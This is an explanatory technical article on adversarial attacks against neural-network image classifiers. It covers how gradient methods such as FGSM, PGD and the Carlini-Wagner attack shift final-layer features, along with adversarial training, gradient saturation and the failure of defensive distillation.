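# Strong adversarial attacks on the final-layer features of image classifiers

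## What are a classifier's final-layer features, and what would it mean to destroy them?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "car". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which process the picture through a series of numerical layers. The settings of these layers, called weights, are learned from labelled examples. An adversarial attack changes the pixels of an image slightly, often too little for a person to notice, so that the network returns a wrong label. The strongest attacks reduce an undefended classifier's accuracy to zero, mainly by changing what its last layers compute. The final-layer features are the list of numbers that the network feeds to its last calculation, which determines the label from those numbers alone.

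### From pixels to a label

A classifier receives a colour image as a list of numbers, three for each pixel, giving its red, green and blue intensities. Image files store these intensities as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Researchers usually rescale them to run from 0 to 1, as Carlini and Wagner (2016) do in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. We call this list x.

AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, is a convenient example because *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) lists the size of each of its layers. The first layer slides 96 filters across the image, each covering a patch of 11 by 11 pixels in all three colours. Four more layers of filters follow, each working on the output of the one before, and produce 9,216 numbers. The next layer turns these into 4,096 numbers, and the layer after that turns those into another 4,096.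 Each layer also sets negative values to zero. The last 4,096 numbers are the final-layer features, written h, or h(x) to show that they depend on the image.

Papers also use other names for these features. Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu (2019), in *FDA*, use "pre-logits", while Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, call the layer the "representation layer" and each of its units a feature. Szegedy and colleagues found little support for treating each unit as a detector for something nameable, such as fur or wheels. The images that most strongly activated a single unit shared a visual theme, but so did the images that most strongly activated a random mixture of units. It is therefore safer to treat h as one point in a high-dimensional space.

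One step remains. The last linear layer holds a row of weights for each class, collected in a table W, and a constant for each class, collected in a list b. It computes

z = Wh + b

where z contains the logits, one score per class. Each logit is a weighted sum of the features plus that class's constant, and the label is the class with the largest logit. The notation follows Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, whose subject is the tendency of these features to gather at one point per class late in training.

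Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. This preserves the order of the classes, so the class with the largest logit is also the most probable. Two quantities measure how well the network has done on an image whose true class is y. The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of y. The margin is the logit of y minus the largest other logit, and a negative margin means the network has misclassified the image.

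W and b are fixed after training, so an attacker who can alter only the image must change h to change the label. How much h must change, and in what way, is an open question.

### A linear layer small enough to check by hand

Suppose a network has two final-layer features and three classes. The weights are (2, 0) for dog, (0, 2) for cat and (−1, −1) for car, and the constants are 0, 0 and 3. A photograph of a dog produces h = (2.0, 1.6), and an attack on the pixels shifts h to (1.7, 1.9).

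| Class | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 4.0 | 68.5% | 3.4 | 39.8% |
| Cat | 3.2 | 30.8% | 3.8 | 59.4% |
| Car | −0.6 | 0.7% | −0.6 | 0.7% |

The margin falls from 0.8 to −0.4 and the label becomes "cat". The shift has length 0.42, about a sixth of the length of h.

The direction of a shift matters at least as much as its length. A shift of (0.3, 0.3) is exactly as long, but it raises the dog and cat logits by the same 0.6 and leaves the margin unchanged. The most damaging direction is along the difference between the two classes' weight rows, where a shift of just over 0.28 is enough. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) describes a similar trained toy model with two hidden dimensions and seven classes. An attack on that model moves the activations of a class 4 image until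 the model labels it class 3.

A real attacker can change h only by changing the image's pixels. To find a pixel change that shifts h in a harmful way, the attacker usually follows gradients, which give the effect of each pixel on the loss.

### Budgets, access and goals

Write δ (delta) for the change to the image. An adversarial example is an altered image x + δ that the classifier labels as something other than y, although δ is small enough that the right answer is still y. "Small enough" needs a number. The perturbation budget ε (epsilon) caps the size of δ, and there are four usual ways of measuring that size:

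- The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value.
- The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ: the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes.
- The L0 norm is the number of values that change at all. Carlini and Wagner count pixels instead, so that a change to any of a pixel's three colours counts once.

The most common budget for small images is an L-infinity norm of 8/255, which lets every value in the image move up or down by eight of the 255 brightness steps, or about 3% of the full range. In an image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 values, changing every value by the full amount gives an L2 norm of about 1.74, while the customary L2 budget for such images is 0.5. But the L2 budget lets an attacker move a single value halfway across its range, which the L-infinity budget rules out, so neither budget contains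 the other.

None of these norms measures what people notice, and Carlini and Wagner say that no such distance does so perfectly. The budgets are conventions, chosen so that the true label should stay the same. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes resistance to such small changes as necessary but not sufficient for robustness. Some networks fail well inside the budget. In an extreme case, Carlini and Wagner made an ImageNet classifier mislabel images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a step of 1/255.

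Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can do neither, and typically can only submit images and receive scores or labels. The US standards agency NIST (2025) recognises a range of grey-box cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights. NIST regards black-box attacks as the most practical, but researchers test mainly with white-box attacks because these show how a model performs against a worst-case adversary.

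An attack may aim for any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or for one chosen wrong label (a targeted attack). Getting a classifier to label a photo of a dog "ostrich" is harder than getting it to give any label other than "dog". How much harder depends on the target, so Carlini and Wagner report results for a random wrong class, the easiest one and the hardest one.

### Image sets and robust accuracy

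Three image datasets recur throughout the research. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplane, cat and truck, with 10,000 images set aside for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). CIFAR-100 has the same format but 100 classes of 600 images each. ImageNet is far larger. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes a benchmark with hundreds of object categories and millions of images. The competition version used in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012) has 1,000 categories and roughly 1.3 million training images.

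Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly after a given attack within a given budget. If a model gets 9,500 of 10,000 test images right and an attack makes it mislabel 9,000 of those, its robust accuracy is 5%. Images that the model gets wrong without any attack also count against robust accuracy, because leaving an image unchanged is always within the budget.

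This figure is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, which Croce and colleagues define as the share of images that the model labels correctly under every allowed change. Computing that share exactly is intractable in general. An attack tries only some of the allowed changes, so when it fails on an image, a better attack may still succeed. A weak attack therefore makes a model look more robust than it is. But if an attack drives accuracy to zero, true robust accuracy is also zero.

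A few combinations of dataset, norm and budget have become standard. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counts 186 defended models in the four RobustBench leaderboard tracks that use norm budgets. Of these, 98 CIFAR-10 models and 38 CIFAR-100 models are tested at L-infinity 8/255, 30 ImageNet models at L-infinity 4/255, and only 20 models, all CIFAR-10, at L2 0.5. Most published robustness scores are therefore for L-infinity attacks, and they may not hold under another norm.

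### What Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013

The term "adversarial examples" comes from the 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues. They took an image, chose a wrong label, and searched for the change with the smallest L2 norm that would make the network return that label. AlexNet correctly classified a varied set of pictures, but labeled them all "ostrich" after barely visible changes. The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale, less than two brightness steps.

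Their experiments on handwritten digits suggest that the attack's harm came from the direction of the change, much as in the worked example above, and not just from damage to the image. In a small network with two hidden layers, an attack with an average distortion of 0.058 reduced accuracy to 0%, while random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors. Even noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable left accuracy at 51%.

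Digits altered to fool one network also caused a 5.9% error rate in a second network trained on entirely different images. When the researchers increased the distortion to 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, compared with less than 3% for random noise of that size. This suggests that adversarial examples are not just an accident of one training run.

The paper describes a simple "car or not" classifier trained on the last-layer features of a network that had learned from unlabelled video frames. Small changes to pictures of cars made this classifier miss them. The paper also gives an upper limit on how much each layer of AlexNet can stretch a small difference between two inputs, ranging from 2.75 to 11 times. Because these limits multiply from layer to layer, they allow a tiny difference in pixels to become a large difference in features, but they do not prove that any real image change grows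 that much.

NIST credits Biggio and colleagues with independently finding a similar gradient-based method in the same year, and traces related attacks on spam filters to 2004.

### Three meanings of "destroy"

Saying that an attack "destroys" a classifier's features can mean that the label changes, that the features move to where another class's features lie, or that the features no longer contain information about the original image. These don't always happen together, so evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for another.

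In the two-feature network, an attack can flip the label without moving the features into another class's group. Suppose that ordinary dog pictures give features near (3, 1), cat pictures near (1, 3) and car pictures near (0, 0). The network labels the attacked dog picture "cat", but its features, at (1.7, 1.9), are 1.3 away from those of a typical cat and only 0.42 from where they started. If cat pictures cluster tightly, these features lie in the empty space between the groups. A stronger attack might move them all the way to (1, 3), where the network would assign "cat" a probability of 98%.

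Even then the information may survive. If an attack sends every dog picture to (1, 3) and every car picture to (0, 2), the network labels both "cat", but a new linear classifier trained on the attacked features (a linear probe) could still tell the dogs from the cars perfectly. Telling them apart would be impossible only if the attack sent both kinds of picture to the same place. Conversely, if an attack sent every image to (3, 1), the features would contain no information about the original image, but dog pictures would still get the right label.

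Trained networks show signs of the same separation. *Diminishing the Effect of Adversarial Perturbations via Refining Feature Representation* (2019) maps deep-layer features in two dimensions, and adversarial examples appear inside the groups of wrong classes, which suggests that their features move there. *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (2021) reports that adversarial images generate novel feature vectors and do not merely turn the appearance of one image into that of another. The two findings are compatible, since a feature vector can lie closer to the wrong class than to its own and still be unlike that of any natural image. A two-dimensional map of a high-dimensional space would also tend to hide such a difference.

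Ganeshan and colleagues reconstructed images from the activations of a late layer in an ImageNet network. After an ordinary attack with PGD, a method that takes repeated gradient steps, the reconstruction looked remarkably like the one from the clean image. Such attacks also turned the same network's final-layer features far from their original direction, with an average cosine distance between 0.41 and 0.51 (0 means the same direction and 1 a right angle). This suggests that features can move far and keep much of their information, although the reconstructions come from a somewhat earlier layer than the distances. When the researchers attacked the features themselves, the reconstruction no longer showed the original image. The original class may persist more plainly in still earlier layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, found that an image of a dog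 altered to be classified as a car still had mostly dog-like features in the intermediate layers.

Each meaning therefore needs its own measurement. Robust accuracy measures only whether labels flip, so it can be zero even when the features still identify every original image. Distances to the typical features of each class can show whether the features moved. Linear probes and reconstructions test whether information survives. A successful probe proves that it does, but a failed one shows only that a linear classifier could not extract it.

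## How does an attack turn small pixel changes into a wrong output?

Most white-box attacks use the gradient of the loss, which contains one number for each pixel value: the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. The calculation runs backwards from the loss to the logits, then to the features, then to the pixels.

### From the loss back to the pixels

Write p for the list of softmax probabilities. For an image of class y, the cross-entropy loss is

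L = −log p_y = −z_y + log(sum of e^(z_k) over all classes k)

When the logit of class k rises, the second term rises at the rate p_k. The first term involves only the true class, where it contributes −1. The gradient at the logits is therefore

∂L/∂z = p − e_y

where e_y is the "one-hot" label, a list with 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class. Take again the two-feature network with the classes dog, cat and car, and the dog picture with probabilities of 68.5%, 30.8% and 0.7%. Its gradient at the logits is (−0.315, 0.308, 0.007). To raise the loss quickly, the dog logit should fall and the cat logit should rise by almost as much. The car logit hardly matters, because the network gives "car" almost no probability.

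The logits are z = Wh + b, so each feature affects the loss through every logit in which it has a weight. Adding up these effects gives the gradient at the features:

∂L/∂h = Wᵀ(p − e_y) = sum over wrong classes k of p_k (w_k − w_y)

Here w_k is the row of W for class k. The loss rises fastest when the features move away from the true class's row and towards the rows of the wrong classes, each weighted by its current probability. For the dog picture, this direction is (−0.64, 0.61), which lowers the first feature and raises the second. It is almost exactly the direction from the dog row to the cat row, the most damaging direction for this picture.

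The gradient shrinks as the network becomes more confident. If the network gave "dog" a probability of 99.99%, the probabilities of the wrong classes would sum to 0.01%, and the gradient would be thousands of times smaller. Attacks therefore often keep the sign of each pixel's gradient and discard its size.

The last stage leads from features to pixels. Let J be the table of rates at which each pixel value changes each feature. Then

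∂L/∂x = Jᵀ Wᵀ (p − e_y)

Suppose that brightening one pixel value changes the two features at the rates −0.2 and 0.1. Its gradient is (−0.2)(−0.64) + (0.1)(0.61), or about 0.19, which is positive, so the attacker should brighten that pixel. In practice, the standard method is backpropagation, which avoids writing out J. It passes the gradient back one layer at a time, multiplying by each layer's weights and setting the gradient to zero for every unit whose output the layer had cut off at zero. One backward pass gives the gradient for every pixel value.

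J depends on the image because different images activate different units. The gradient is therefore strictly accurate only for very small changes to the image. The main question about how these attacks work is how accurate the gradient remains for larger changes.

### Why many tiny changes add up

Consider first a model for which the gradient is exact everywhere. A linear classifier takes the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, multiplies each by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, and adds the results into a score. A positive score means one class and a negative score the other. An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 lowers every value that has a positive weight and raises every value that has a negative one, each by the full 8/255. Every one of these changes lowers the score by about 0.0003, and together they lower it by

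3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

Noise of the same size with random signs shifts the score much less, because some of its changes raise the score and others lower it, so they mostly cancel. The typical shift is √3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.017. The attack shifts the score 55 times as much, although both change every pixel value by the same amount.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. Researchers now call this the linear explanation. In a linear model with n input values and an average weight size of m, changing each value by up to ε can move the score by up to εmn, so the effect grows with the number of pixels even when ε stays fixed. Researchers had earlier guessed that the cause was the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. Designers choose nearly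 linear components on purpose because they make networks easier to train.

The same arithmetic gives the distance from an image to the boundary between two classes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this distance, for a linear classifier, as a normalised margin. The L-infinity distance is the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights, here 30.72, so an image with a score of 0.5 lies 0.016 from the boundary, or about four brightness steps. The L2 distance is the score divided by the Euclidean length of the weights, here 0.55, which gives 0.90 for the same image. An L-infinity attack at 8/255 would therefore change the predicted class, but an L2 attack at the usual budget of 0.5 would not.

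### One step: the fast gradient sign method

If a deep network is close to linear around an image, an attacker can treat its gradient as the weights of a linear model and spend the whole budget at once. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∂L/∂x)

No attack within the L-infinity budget can do better than FGSM on a linear two-class model. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, a set of small grey-scale images of handwritten digits. FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%, though people can still read the digits after a change of that size. The same attack caused an error rate of 89.4% in a deeper network trained on all ten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers.

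FGSM is much weaker on larger images. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) ran it on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images against Inception v3, a standard classifier of the time. Even the smallest perturbation budgets (ε) halved the accuracy, but it then stayed about the same until ε reached 32 of the 255 brightness steps, a sixteenfold increase along the same direction. This suggests that a gradient taken at the original image becomes unreliable further away from it.

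### Many steps: the iterative method and PGD

The remedy is to take small steps and recompute the gradient after each. Kurakin and colleagues called this the basic iterative method. Each step changes every pixel value by α and then clips the result so that it stays within ε of the original image:

x_(t+1) = Clip(x_t + α · sign(∂L/∂x at x_t))

The iterative method used a step size α of one brightness step and ran for the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε steps, which is ten steps for ε = 8. When the budget ε was below 48, it produced better adversarial images than FGSM, with much finer changes.

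Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used the same update under its name from optimisation theory, projected gradient descent (PGD), and began from a random point within the budget:

x_0 = x + random change of at most ε

x_(t+1) = Π(x_t + α · sign(∂L/∂x at x_t))

The symbol Π stands for projection, which replaces a point outside the allowed set with the nearest point inside it. The attack increases the loss L, but its name includes "descent" because increasing L is the same as decreasing −L. The table shows how one step changes three pixel values, with ε = 8 and α = 2 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

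| Original value | Allowed range | After random start | Sign of gradient | After step | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 112 to 128 | 127 | + | 129 | 128 |
| 60 | 52 to 68 | 57 | − | 55 | 55 |
| 3 | 0 to 11 | 1 | − | −1 | 0 |

The first value goes outside the budget, so projection moves it back to the edge. The second stays inside, so projection doesn't change it. The third would become darker than black, which no image file can store. The attacker then runs the altered image through the network, computes a new gradient, and repeats the process. For an L2 budget, the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to length α, and projection shrinks the whole change δ to length ε if it is longer.

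A targeted attack replaces the true class y with a chosen wrong class t and goes down the loss instead of up:

x_(t+1) = Π(x_t − α · sign(∂L(x_t, target)/∂x))

A targeted attack moves the features h towards the target's weight row and away from the rows of the classes to which the network currently assigns high probability. To get the dog picture labelled "car", the attacker should lower both features, in the direction (−2.36, −1.61). The untargeted attack would lower one feature, raise the other and end at "cat". Kurakin and colleagues always targeted the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability, because an untargeted attack on ImageNet often only changes the label from one breed of sled dog to another.

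*On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual settings for CIFAR images as ε = 8/255 and ten steps of 2/255. Ten steps can move a pixel value by up to 20/255. The allowed range is only 16/255 wide, so a pixel that starts at one edge can reach the other. Both the untargeted and targeted versions of the attack can reduce the accuracy of an ordinarily trained network to 0%.

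PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst allowed change. The loss has many separate peaks within the budget, and the attack climbs whichever one is near its starting point. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The peaks were far apart and in nearly perpendicular directions, but the loss was almost the same at each. The researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher peaks. Later attacks improved on PGD, mostly by using other losses and step-size rules, but the experiment explains why such a simple method works so reliably.

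### Training against the attack

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights, written θ, to make the average loss small. Adversarial training makes the loss small on the attacked images instead. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ the average of [maximum over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)]

For each batch of images, training runs the PGD attack against the current network to approximate the inner maximum, then updates the weights on the resulting adversarial examples to work toward the outer minimum. By Danskin's theorem, an update computed at the exact inner maximum reduces the outer quantity if the functions are smooth. Neural networks of this kind are not smooth and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

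Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on an equal mix of clean and FGSM images. Its error rate under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, while training on random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86% or higher. Mądry and colleagues later found that CIFAR-10 networks trained on FGSM images with ε = 8 overfitted to FGSM and showed no robustness against PGD, a stronger attack.

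For their main CIFAR-10 result, they made the layers of a residual network ten times wider. In a residual network, each block of layers adds a correction to its input. They trained the network against PGD with seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8. With ordinary training, the same network reached 95.2% clean accuracy. The adversarially trained network scored as follows.

| Attack at L-infinity 8/255 | Accuracy |
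|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| PGD, 30 steps, with a loss from Carlini and Wagner | 46.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps, made on a separately trained copy | 64.2% |

The network lost about eight points of accuracy on clean images, but it still classified 45.8% of images correctly under the hardest attack, which reduces undefended networks to zero. Mądry and colleagues called their result far from satisfactory. Two years later Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, attacked the published model once for each wrong class and counted an image as misclassified if any attempt succeeded. The model's accuracy was 44.54%, close to the original figure. The best classifiers are now considerably more accurate under attack.

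Training against PGD depends on network size and computing power. Small networks sometimes ended up predicting the same class for every image. Every attack step needs another backward pass, so the computation required for training rises roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

### How well does the linear explanation hold?

The linear explanation predicts that harmful changes to a deep network's input should fill broad regions, because any change that points roughly along the gradient should work. Goodfellow and colleagues moved a digit along its FGSM direction and found that the logits changed nearly linearly and the wrong label was stable over a wide range. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, started from each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images and searched for the directions in which the boundary is closest, each perpendicular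 to all the earlier ones. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly, and was still small after 50 directions. In ordinarily trained networks, the changes were still hard to see at that point. This is good evidence against the older idea that adversarial examples are rare points scattered among correctly classified ones.

Another prediction is that vulnerability increases with the number of pixels. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) tested this by shrinking high-resolution images to a series of smaller sizes, which varied the number of pixels but kept the content the same. At higher resolution, attacks needed less distortion to reach the same success rate. Forcing a particular wrong class took only slightly more distortion than causing any error, and the difference shrank as the images grew.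 The experiment cannot separate the effect of high-dimensional geometry from that of network design, and the paper leaves the cause open.

Mathematical results on networks with random weights support the same conclusion. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) proves that if each layer is smaller than the one before it, most inputs x have an adversarial example at an L2 distance of order ‖x‖/√d, where d is the number of input values. For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) proves that one gradient step is enough for two-layer networks, and *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the result to deeper fully connected networks. These proofs show that a network can be vulnerable even if nothing went wrong in training. They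 are less informative about trained networks, whose weights are far from random.

If a network were linear within the budget, one gradient step would do as much damage as twenty. This is the explanation's most specific prediction, and the one it gets most wrong. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) reports attacks on an undefended residual network on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 4/255. The network kept 38.0% accuracy under FGSM, which takes one step, but only 0.2% under PGD with 20 steps. The first gradient is therefore enough to fool the network on most images, and recomputing the gradient at each step fools it on nearly all the rest.

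Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, measured how much the gradient changes between an image and its FGSM version. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning exactly linear within each of a huge number of small regions. Sotoudeh and Thakur computed every region boundary on the straight line between the two images. The line crossed many regions, more than a line of equal length in a random direction did. On average, the gradients along the line differed from the starting gradient by more than 250%. They concluded that the core assumption of the linear explanation is false. This is right if the explanation requires the image and its adversarial example to share one linear region. But FGSM can still succeed when the gradient changes greatly, as long as the loss generally rises along the attack's path.

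The attack is also helped by the curvature of the loss, which is the rate at which the gradient changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the curvature was large in only a few directions, and that the gradient was much closer to the most curved direction than a random direction would be. The cosine of the angle between them averaged 0.43, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. An attacker who follows the gradient therefore tends to enter a region where the loss rises faster than it would if the gradient stayed constant. In most other directions the curvature is close to zero, which, according to *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), explains why random noise does so little harm.

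The claim that networks are "too linear" needs the most correction, because adversarial training makes them more linear. After Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained their network further on adversarial examples, its accuracy was 61.0% under FGSM and 56.9% under 20-step PGD, so the one-step attack had become nearly as effective as the 20-step one. They then trained a network without adversarial examples, adding only a penalty on curvature. At 8/255 it kept 36.3% accuracy under PGD, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training and 0.0% for ordinary training. Low curvature therefore seems to be a cause of robustness.

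An inequality from Qin and colleagues shows how both observations can be true. For any allowed change δ,

|L(x + δ) − L(x)| ≤ |δ · ∂L/∂x| + γ

where γ is the largest error that the straight-line prediction makes anywhere within the budget. The first term measures slope and the second measures bending, and an attacker can exploit either. A linear model has γ = 0 but is vulnerable if it is steep. In the example with 3,072 values, weights of ±0.001 in place of ±0.01 would give a model that is just as linear, yet the attack would shift its score by only 0.096. Robustness requires gentle slopes as well as little bending.

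A network's loss surface can also bend without the network being robust. Qin and colleagues measured γ during adversarial training on CIFAR-10. It was around 10 with one or two PGD steps per image and around 0.1 with four or more. Training against a weak attack had made the loss surface so irregular that a few gradient steps could not find the adversarial examples that still existed nearby.

A rival explanation is that the set of images a network confidently assigns to a class extends in nearly every dimension of image space, and so lies close enough to every image that a short move can reach any class. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) sampled this set by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network gave the class a probability above 90%. For an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, the samples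 varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while natural images of a class vary in about 10 to 20. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets were more robust. Part of the high figure probably comes from the sampling, since each sample keeps much of the noise it started from. The linear explanation would also predict that so little movement can turn noise into a confident "cat", so the two explanations may largely describe the same fact, one through the slope at a single image and the other through the shape of the whole class.

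## What makes one attack stronger than another?

Researchers measure an attack's strength in two ways. They can fix the perturbation budget and count how many images the attack makes the network misclassify, so that the stronger attack leaves a lower robust accuracy. They can also measure how large a change the attack needs, using a minimum-norm attack, which searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification for each image. The stronger attack then finds smaller changes. Either comparison is fair only if the attacks are tested on the same network and images, under the same norm, and preferably with a similar amount of computation.

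The two measures can rank attacks differently. Suppose attack A needs changes with L2 norms of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9 on four images, and attack B needs 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.6. B's average is smaller (0.35 against 0.45), but within a budget of 0.5 A succeeds on three images and B on only two. An attack is stronger by both measures if it finds a smaller change on every image.

Accuracy at a fixed budget is often useless for comparing attacks on an undefended network, because several attacks reduce it to 0% at the usual budgets. Researchers therefore rank attacks either on adversarially trained networks or by the size of the change. Carlini and Wagner used the size of the change. For the easiest wrong class on CIFAR-10, their L2 attack needed an average change of 0.17, while DeepFool, an earlier attack that repeatedly treats the network as linear, needed 0.85. Both succeeded on every image. Under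 the L-infinity norm, the basic iterative method did slightly better than Carlini and Wagner's attack on the same task, with an average change of 0.0078 against 0.0092. Their L2 attack was also typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones.

Most gradient attacks follow the same loop as PGD but differ in the loss they maximize, the size and number of their steps, where they start, and how many times they restart.

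### When cross-entropy gives no direction

If a three-class network gives an image logits of (4, 1, 0) and the first class is correct, the softmax probabilities are 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits is then (−0.064, 0.047, 0.017). These values are small, but PGD can still use them because it keeps only the sign of each pixel's gradient.

Multiplying every logit by 100 gives (400, 100, 0). This does not change the order of the classes for any image, so the network makes the same decisions and is exactly as robust as before. But the probability of the second class is now e^(−300), or about 10^(−130), and that of the third is about 10^(−174). The smallest positive number that the usual 32-bit format can hold is about 10^(−45), so the computer rounds both probabilities to zero and the first to exactly 1, and the gradient becomes (0, 0, 0).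 The sign of zero is zero, so PGD does not change any pixel. The image then counts as robust even if an adversarial example lies nearby.

Researchers call this saturation, and it begins well before a factor of 100. The true class's entry in the gradient is its probability minus 1, which rounds to zero once the gap between the top two logits exceeds about 17. The runner-up's entry is its own probability, which doesn't round to zero until the gap reaches about 103.

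*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) tested for saturation on a defended CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues. It ran 100 steps of PGD on the network as published, then again with the logits divided by 10, 100 or 1,000. Without the division, nearly every entry in the gradient was zero and PGD had almost no effect. Dividing the logits doesn't change any of the network's decisions, but it was enough to make the attack work.

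Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, built the same correction into the loss. Before each step, their attack divides the logits by the gap between the top two, then multiplies them by a factor chosen to make the gradient as large as possible. If that factor is 1, the logits (4, 1, 0) and (400, 100, 0) both become (1.33, 0.33, 0), so both give the gradient (−0.39, 0.23, 0.16). On the network by Atzmon and colleagues, 100 steps with ordinary cross-entropy reduced accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.12%. The rescaled loss reduced it to 40.12% with the same number of steps and step sizes.

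On most of the other CIFAR-10 networks in the same test, rescaling lowered robust accuracy by only one to three points. Yu and colleagues attribute the attack's whole improvement to smaller rounding errors, but their experiment cannot establish that, because rescaling also changes how much each wrong class contributes to the gradient. With logits (4, 1, 0), the second class counts for 2.7 times as much as the third. Dividing the logits by the gap between the largest two reduces this to 1.4 times. Some of the smaller drops in accuracy may come from this more even weighting.

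### Defensive distillation and the Carlini–Wagner attack

Saturation first misled researchers on a large scale in the case of defensive distillation, a defence that seemed to stop almost every attack. It works in four steps:

1. Train a network with its logits divided by a constant T, called the temperature, before softmax.
2. Record the probabilities that this network gives for each training image.
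3. Train a second network of the same shape to reproduce those probabilities, again dividing its logits by T.
4. Use the second network without the division.

The last step causes the saturation. During training, the second network has to produce very large logits because the division shrinks them before they reach softmax. Without the division, softmax receives these logits at full size. With T = 100, Carlini and Wagner found that the sum of the absolute logits averaged 482, compared with 5.8 in the same network trained normally. The gradients for most images rounded to zero.

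The original evaluation reported that distillation cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. On MNIST, the success rate fell as the temperature rose, from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100. The higher temperature mainly made the gradient harder to compute, although the trend made distillation look like a defence with adjustable strength.

Two papers by Carlini and Wagner overturned the result. The shorter one, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), modified a standard attack by shrinking the inputs to softmax and making two other minor changes. The modified attack forced a chosen wrong label on 96.4% of MNIST images while changing 4.7% of the pixels on average.

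The longer paper introduced a new attack that does not use softmax at all. For a target class t, it minimises

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max( (largest logit other than z_t) − z_t , −κ )

The first term keeps the change small. The second measures how far the target class's logit is below the highest logit among the other classes. With κ = 0, f reaches zero as soon as the target's logit matches that one, and from then on the search only shrinks the change. A larger κ requires the target's logit to be higher by κ, which produces more confident misclassifications. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms, and the attack finds a good value by bisection. The attack keeps every pixel between black and white by writing it as (tanh(w) + 1)/2 and searching over w, which can take any value.

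The gradient of f cannot saturate. If the logits are (400, 100, 0) and the target is the second class, f is 300, and its gradient with respect to the logits is +1 for the first class and −1 for the second. The gradient would be the same for logits of (4, 1, 0).

| | Ordinary network | Distilled network |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate of earlier attacks | 95% | 0.5% |
| Success rate of the Carlini–Wagner attacks (L0, L2 and L-infinity) | 100% | 100% |
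| Average L2 change needed by the Carlini–Wagner attack, MNIST | 1.76 | 2.2 |
| Average L2 change needed by the Carlini–Wagner attack, CIFAR-10 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

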